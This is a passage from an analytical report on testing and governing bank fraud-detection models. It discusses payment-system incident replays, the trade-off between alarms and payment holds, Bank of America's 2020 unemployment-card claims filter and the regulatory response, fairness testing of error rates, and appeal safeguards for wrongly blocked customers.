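Replaying past incidents gives the tester less influence over the test. The operator could insert 35 payments with the sizes and timing of the Bangladesh instructions into an ordinary day's records. The operator's own past outages are even better, because it has the real payments from those days. In both cases, it should measure how long the detector takes to raise an alarm and how much money leaves before it does.

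However, there are too few incidents to estimate a detection rate reliably. If a detector caught all five incidents in a replay, its detection rate could be as low as 55%, because a detector with that rate would catch all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The 35 Bangladesh instructions count as one incident because the same thieves sent them all.

Attack exercises can produce cases the designers did not think of. Supervisors already work with ethical hackers who imitate real attackers under a framework called TIBER, as Noemi de Guzman, an IT supervisor at the National Bank of Belgium, describes in *The 2025 financial and market infrastructures and payment services report*. Those exercises mainly test whether someone can break in. To test a detector, the operator could assume the break-in has succeeded and ask an outside team to steal as much as possible in a copy of the system. The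 team should run the exercise once without knowing how the detector works and once with full knowledge, as a corrupt employee might have. A team that knew the Canadian design would probably try the 40 afternoon payments almost at once.

All these tests need a limit on the number of alerts. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that operators could be unable to review them in time if there are too many. Suppose staff can investigate ten a day. If 2.4% of 35,000 payments reach the isolation forest, staff will look at an attack only if it ranks in the top ten of about 840 payments. The operator should therefore count an invented payment as detected only if it ranks in the top ten.

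Even a perfect detector would raise mostly false alarms under this limit. With one attack every ten years and 250 working days a year, staff would investigate about 25,000 payments for each attack. They may well stop taking the alerts seriously, so the operator should occasionally insert a test alert to check whether they respond.

### Raising an alarm or stopping a payment

The Canadian framework scores payments that have already settled, so it can raise an alarm but can't stop the payment it flags. An alarm can still prevent most of the loss if the thieves send several payments. Suppose they send 20 payments of C$50 million, five minutes apart. The detector flags the first, and staff need 20 minutes to call the bank and block its account. By then four payments have settled, for a total loss of C$200 million, but the block stops the other C$800 million.

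A detector that held the first payment before settlement, and then every later payment from the same bank, would also save the remaining C$200 million. If one such attack happened every ten years, the saving would average C$20 million a year. The detector would also hold ten legitimate payments a day, or about 2,500 a year. Holding payments is therefore worthwhile only if a wrongful hold costs less than C$8,000 on average.

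Most holds would cost far less. At an interest rate of 4%, delaying a C$4 million payment by half an hour costs about C$9. But a few holds could be extremely expensive, because holding one very large payment could delay dozens of others. In the Canadian study, the time since a bank last received a payment was one of the best predictors of when it would send one, which suggests that banks often wait for incoming money before sending payments.

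The worst case is a crisis such as Covid-19, when the classifier's error rate was 19 times its normal rate. If the number of flagged payments rose in proportion, the operator would have about 190 a day to review instead of ten, which would take 63 hours of staff time at 20 minutes each. If the detector only raised alerts, staff would leave most of them unread and the payments would settle as usual. If it held all the flagged payments, it could prevent the system from completing the day's settlement when banks most needed the money. Under Principle 17, operators should avoid this kind of disruption.

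The two detectors could use identical code, but the operator should ask for different evidence before using them:

| Question | Detector that raises an alarm | Detector that holds payments |
|---|---|---|
| Does it find attacks? | It catches some replays and exercises that existing rules miss | It also catches them early enough to save clearly more than an alarm would |
| How many false positives are acceptable? | As many as staff can investigate on most days | No more than a fixed cap, even on holidays, at quarter-end and in a crisis |
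| What happens to other payments? | Little evidence needed | Simulations of past days show how far each hold delays other banks |
| What if it fails? | Staff notice that the alerts have stopped | Payments continue without it, and staff have practised releasing held ones |
| How should live use begin? | With a few months of parallel running | With a long period as an alarm only, then holds on a few types of payment |

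An operator that keeps its existing controls could reasonably introduce the alarm on fairly thin evidence, perhaps invented anomalies and a few replays, because a missed attack would leave it no worse off than before. A higher detection rate on invented anomalies would do little to justify holds, because their main danger is to legitimate payments. Unlike attacks, legitimate payments are plentiful, so the operator can test for that danger on years of real data.

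It can also limit the harm by releasing each held payment automatically after 30 minutes unless staff decide otherwise. The hold has to be longer than the 20 minutes staff need to respond, or the thieves' payments would go through before anyone checked them.

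## Legitimate customers blocked by fraud systems

When a bank wrongly freezes a family's only account, the family may miss the rent, whereas a wrongly delayed payment between two banks in a central payment system usually costs a few dollars in interest. Regulators found that Bank of America wrongly froze the accounts of tens of thousands of unemployed people in 2020 and 2021. The legal cases that followed have revealed far more about how the bank introduced its fraud check than banks normally disclose.

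### Bank of America's claims filter

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 states on prepaid debit cards. Thieves stole from many of the cards, and in 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, penalised the bank for how it had handled customers' reports of theft. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), staff investigating a report could at first compare where a withdrawal was made with where the customer lived, look at footage from the bank's cash machines and contact the customer. Reports surged in the summer of 2020, and on 28 September the bank replaced this work with an automated filter.

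If a claim met any of the filter's three indicators, the bank automatically decided that no error had occurred and froze the customer's account. A bank could make the same mistakes with a model that scores payments, although this bank used the filter only on claims about money that had already left the account.

The first indicator covered withdrawals made with a PIN, so every claim of ATM theft triggered it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2025). Lindsay McClure, one of the plaintiffs, says someone withdrew $1,003 in Los Angeles while she was more than 100 miles away. The bank rejected her claim one business day after she filed it and later froze her account for 55 days.

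The CFPB concluded that the bank knew, or should have known, that the filter would reject some genuine claims. In an internal presentation that September, the bank acknowledged that identifying fraud would require "a detailed review of specific accounts", which the volume of claims made "unmanageable". The bank still relied on the filter alone until June 2021 to reject claims from over 100,000 cardholders. It also ran the filter on older claims in California and reversed more than 11,000 refunds that it had told customers were permanent.

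From 4 October to 2 December 2020, the bank failed to freeze the accounts that the filter flagged. It discovered the problem and froze most of them around 17 December. To regain access, Californians generally had to prove their identity to the state's employment department, which the bank had not told about the filter. In August, the department had been resolving only 1% of incoming calls.

The CFPB fined the bank $100 million and the OCC (2022) fined it $125 million. Both also ordered compensation. The bank neither admitted nor denied the CFPB's findings.

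### Which checks would have caught the failures

| Failure | Check that would probably have caught it |
|---|---|
| The filter rejected genuine claims | Running it on claims that staff had already investigated |
| The bank did not freeze flagged accounts for two months | Testing the live system and comparing the daily numbers of flagged and frozen accounts |
| Customers could not get their accounts unfrozen | Releasing the filter to 1% of claims first and timing how long customers took to regain access |
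| The bank reversed old refunds | Requiring separate approval for each new use |
| Early rejection letters in California did not mention the freeze | Following a test customer through every message and phone call |

The bank nearly ran the first check by accident. When it applied the filter to old claims, the results contradicted its own investigators' decisions more than 11,000 times. Validators could have reinvestigated a random 200 of these claims. If 150 had proved genuine, they would have known that about 75% of the reversals were wrong, give or take 6 percentage points. Instead, the bank accepted the filter's result every time. Some of the investigators' decisions in these cases were probably wrong, but the bank had no good reason to assume they all were.

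The failed freezes left flagged accounts open for two months, so the bank could have measured how much fraud happened in them before deciding whether freezing them was worthwhile.

According to the CFPB, the bank already had reason to expect errors, so better tests might not have been enough. The bank also needed someone with the authority to refuse approval, or to require that a person review each case before a freeze.

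The filter would almost certainly not count as a model under SR 26-2. The first indicator is a fixed condition, and details of the other two are under seal. Even if the bank chose all three by statistical analysis, checking a claim against them is hardly complex and does not produce a quantitative estimate. A bank could therefore leave such a filter out of its model inventory and never validate it. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies let each bank choose controls for such tools through its own governance.

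### The consumer law that applied

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act requires a bank to investigate in good faith when a customer reports an error, such as a transfer they did not authorise, and to have a reasonable basis for rejecting the claim. The bank must finish within 10 business days, or within 45 calendar days if it provisionally refunds the money. Some claims, including those about debit-card purchases in shops, can take 90 days. If the bank rejects a claim, it has three business days to explain its findings. The bank also bears the burden of proving that the customer authorised the transfer, so a filter that rejects every claim about a PIN withdrawal effectively shifts that burden to the customer.

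A separate law bans unfair and abusive practices in consumer finance. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. They cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The CFPB found that the freezes in California met all three conditions. It called the reversed refunds abusive because the bank took unreasonable advantage of customers who could not protect themselves.

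Congress passed both laws, so they bind a bank regardless of the status of guidance on model risk. They apply to how the bank treats its customers, whichever tool it uses, so proving that the filter was not a model or producing a validation report would not have helped Bank of America.

Customers have less protection when a model declines their genuine payments. No money has left the account, so the bank usually has no unauthorised transfer to investigate. Customers may have to rely on their contract with the bank or on the ban on unfair practices, but substantial injury from one declined purchase would be hard to prove.

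### Enforcement by late 2026

Both laws are still in force, but federal agencies have become less active in enforcing consumer law. *CFPB Enforcement Actions Dismissed or Terminated Under Trump's CFPB*, a July 2026 memo by Protect Borrowers, Consumer Federation of America, and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, counts 23 pending public enforcement actions that the CFPB has permanently dismissed. The three groups oppose the policy. *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (Hill, 2026) reports that the OCC has also ended its order against Bank of America. Ending an order is weaker evidence of leniency, because regulators often do so once a bank has complied.

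Fair-lending rules have changed more. Under the disparate-impact approach, a practice can be discriminatory if it harms one group more than another without sufficient justification, even unintentionally. The CFPB removed this approach from its rules on equal access to credit, effective 21 July 2026, but courts may not agree with the CFPB's reading of the law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that the rule faces at least two lawsuits. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). But California's legislature has passed a bill to strengthen state enforcement, according to Place's *As feds retreat,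 California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (2026).

These rules cover credit, so they mainly matter for credit cards and loan applications, and they never clearly applied to models that screen bank transfers or debit cards. But the change gives American banks one less reason to check whether any of their fraud models treat some groups worse than others.

Customers can still sue. The Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* reports that a federal judge ruled in August 2026 that the bank must face trial on claims by more than 100,000 Californians, with triple and punitive damages possible. The bank says it has already repaid everyone in full, according to American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*. It also argues that the group includes criminals who obtained benefits by fraud. The ruling does not decide who is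 right. Such lawsuits can be expensive enough to deter other banks, but this one will reach trial about six years after the account freezes began.

### Testing for unequal error rates

A bank can check whether a model treats one group worse by comparing false positive rates, the share of each group's legitimate payments or customers that the model blocks. This is fairly easy for groups the bank can identify from its records, such as customers over 70 or those who joined in the past three months. Banks usually do not record race or ethnicity for ordinary accounts, so they have to infer it.

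A common American method uses surnames and addresses:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

The first term is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and the second is the share of the group that lives in the area. The bank multiplies the two terms for each group and scales the results to add up to 1. The method works poorly where groups share many surnames, as Black and white Americans do, and it can mislabel people who take a spouse's name.

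Even accurate probabilities may not settle the question. Suppose a bank has 200,000 honest customers, half in group A and half in group B, and sorts them by name and address into two equal pools. Group A makes up 80% of the first pool and 20% of the second. In one month the model wrongly blocks 840 people in the first pool (0.84%) and 360 in the second (0.36%). If the chance of being blocked depends only on the group, with rates *a* and *b*, then:

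0.8a + 0.2b = 0.84%

0.2a + 0.8b = 0.36%

The solution is *a* = 1% and *b* = 0.2%, which would mean the model blocks members of group A five times as often as members of group B. But the bank's counts fit equally well if the model is instead reacting to something that everyone in the first pool shares, such as living in an area with many stolen cards. Both groups would then be blocked at a rate of 0.84% in the first pool and 0.36% in the second. The overall rates would be 0.74% for group A and 0.46% for group B, a ratio of only 1.6.

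The bank could ask a random sample of blocked customers which group they belong to. Group A would make up 83% of the blocked customers under the first explanation and 62% under the second. With 500 answers, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the bank could easily tell the two explanations apart, provided members of both groups are equally willing to answer.

Uddin proposes a different test, which infers race from billing postcodes and compares the average SHAP values of the ten most important inputs across areas. Uddin found no significant differences on the IEEE-CIS payments. However, these averages cover all payments, while false positives come from the small share with the highest scores. A model could pass this test and still block one group far more often, so a bank should compare error rates across groups directly.

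Unequal rates do not necessarily mean that the model is badly built. If *p* is the share of payments that are fraudulent, then:

False positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × p ÷ (1 − p)

At the medium-sized bank in the earlier examples, recall is 80%, precision is 17% and *p* is 0.05%, which gives a false positive rate of 0.2%. If thieves target one group twice as often and the model has the same recall and precision for everyone, that group's false positive rate is 0.4%. The bank cannot equalise the false positive rates without making recall or precision unequal, unless the model is perfect. It can look for inputs that better distinguish honest customers from thieves in the more heavily targeted group, or ask customers in that group to confirm doubtful payments instead of blocking them.

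### Victims of fraud and customers wrongly blocked

Candace Koole, another plaintiff in the California case, might have benefited from stricter checks on withdrawals and more lenient checks on fraud claims. She says someone withdrew $8,760 from her benefits account over nine days in December 2020, mostly $1,000 a day. A model that blocked the card after the second withdrawal would have saved her $6,760. But when she reported the theft, the bank rejected her claim and froze her account for 77 days.

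The argument for blocking more payments is that stolen money often can't be recovered, while a bank can lift a mistaken block. Criminals also exploit lenient checks. The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* acknowledges that many people who had fraudulently obtained benefits then filed false theft claims to get more. If Bank of America had paid every claim without checking it, it would have rewarded these people and probably attracted others.

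The argument for blocking fewer customers is that a mistaken block can do permanent damage. Some Bank of America customers faced eviction, foreclosure or the loss of a car, and a later refund may not undo these. The poorest customers suffer most because they are the least likely to have savings or a second account. Banks also have less incentive to prevent this harm than to prevent theft, because wrongly blocked customers may get no compensation unless they complain or sue.

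A cost-based threshold should be much higher for freezing an account than for briefly holding a payment. The medium-sized bank flags about five honest payments for every fraud it catches. With one-hour holds, stopping a $500 fraud delays five honest customers by an hour each, which seems reasonable. If the bank instead freezes their accounts for 77 days, stopping the same fraud leaves those customers without access to their money for a combined 385 days. When someone has copied a card, the bank can often block that card and issue a new one while leaving the customer's money available.

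### Notice, appeals and time limits

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction* (June 2021) shows what safeguards might look like in practice. The bank and the plaintiffs worked out its wording together. If the bank blocked an account because of the filter alone, it had to email the customer within one business day, if it had an email address, and send a letter within three. The notice had to explain why the account was blocked and how to unblock it. Customers could prove their identity by phone or at a branch, and the bank had to staff its phone lines so that the average wait was at most five minutes, 90% of the time.

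Before releasing a model, a bank can estimate how many staff it will need to handle appeals. The medium-sized bank flags about 670 legitimate payments a day. If half of the affected customers call and each call takes 15 minutes, the bank needs about 84 hours of staff time a day, or 12 people working seven hours each. If a fault made the model flag five times as many payments, the bank would need 60 people. It should therefore switch to milder responses automatically when waiting times pass a set limit.

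Successful appeals also reveal false positives weeks before other evidence arrives. But the bank should not assume that customers who do not appeal are criminals, because some give up and others never learn how to complain. For months, Bank of America let Californians avoid the state's identity check only if their hardship complaints reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press.

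A bank that suspects money laundering may be legally barred from telling the customer about its report to the authorities, but it can still say that the account is restricted and whom to contact.

Since 30 October 2024, Britain's Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have let a bank delay certain domestic sterling transfers if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has defrauded or deceived the payer. A bank normally has to deliver a payment ordered on Monday by the end of Tuesday. If it establishes its grounds by then, it can take until the end of Friday to decide whether to make the payment, but it must use the extra time to contact the customer or others, such as the police. It must also tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything they need to do, unless that would be unlawful. The bank is liable for interest and charges that the delay causes the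 customer.

These rules suit scams, where a conversation with the bank may persuade a victim to cancel. British banks have a strong incentive to use the extra time, because since October 2024 they have generally had to refund scam victims up to £85,000. But a delay of four business days could make a house purchase fall through, and compensation for interest and charges would not cover that loss. The limit applies only to payments, so it does not stop a bank from freezing a whole account for longer.

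A bank has to decide what happens if nobody reviews a held payment in time. Automatic release would help a scammer who tells the victim to wait, while automatic refusal would block honest customers' payments because of the bank's own delay. It is safer to pass the case to a senior employee well before the deadline. The bank can test this before launch by leaving some simulated holds unattended and checking that each one reaches someone with the authority to decide.
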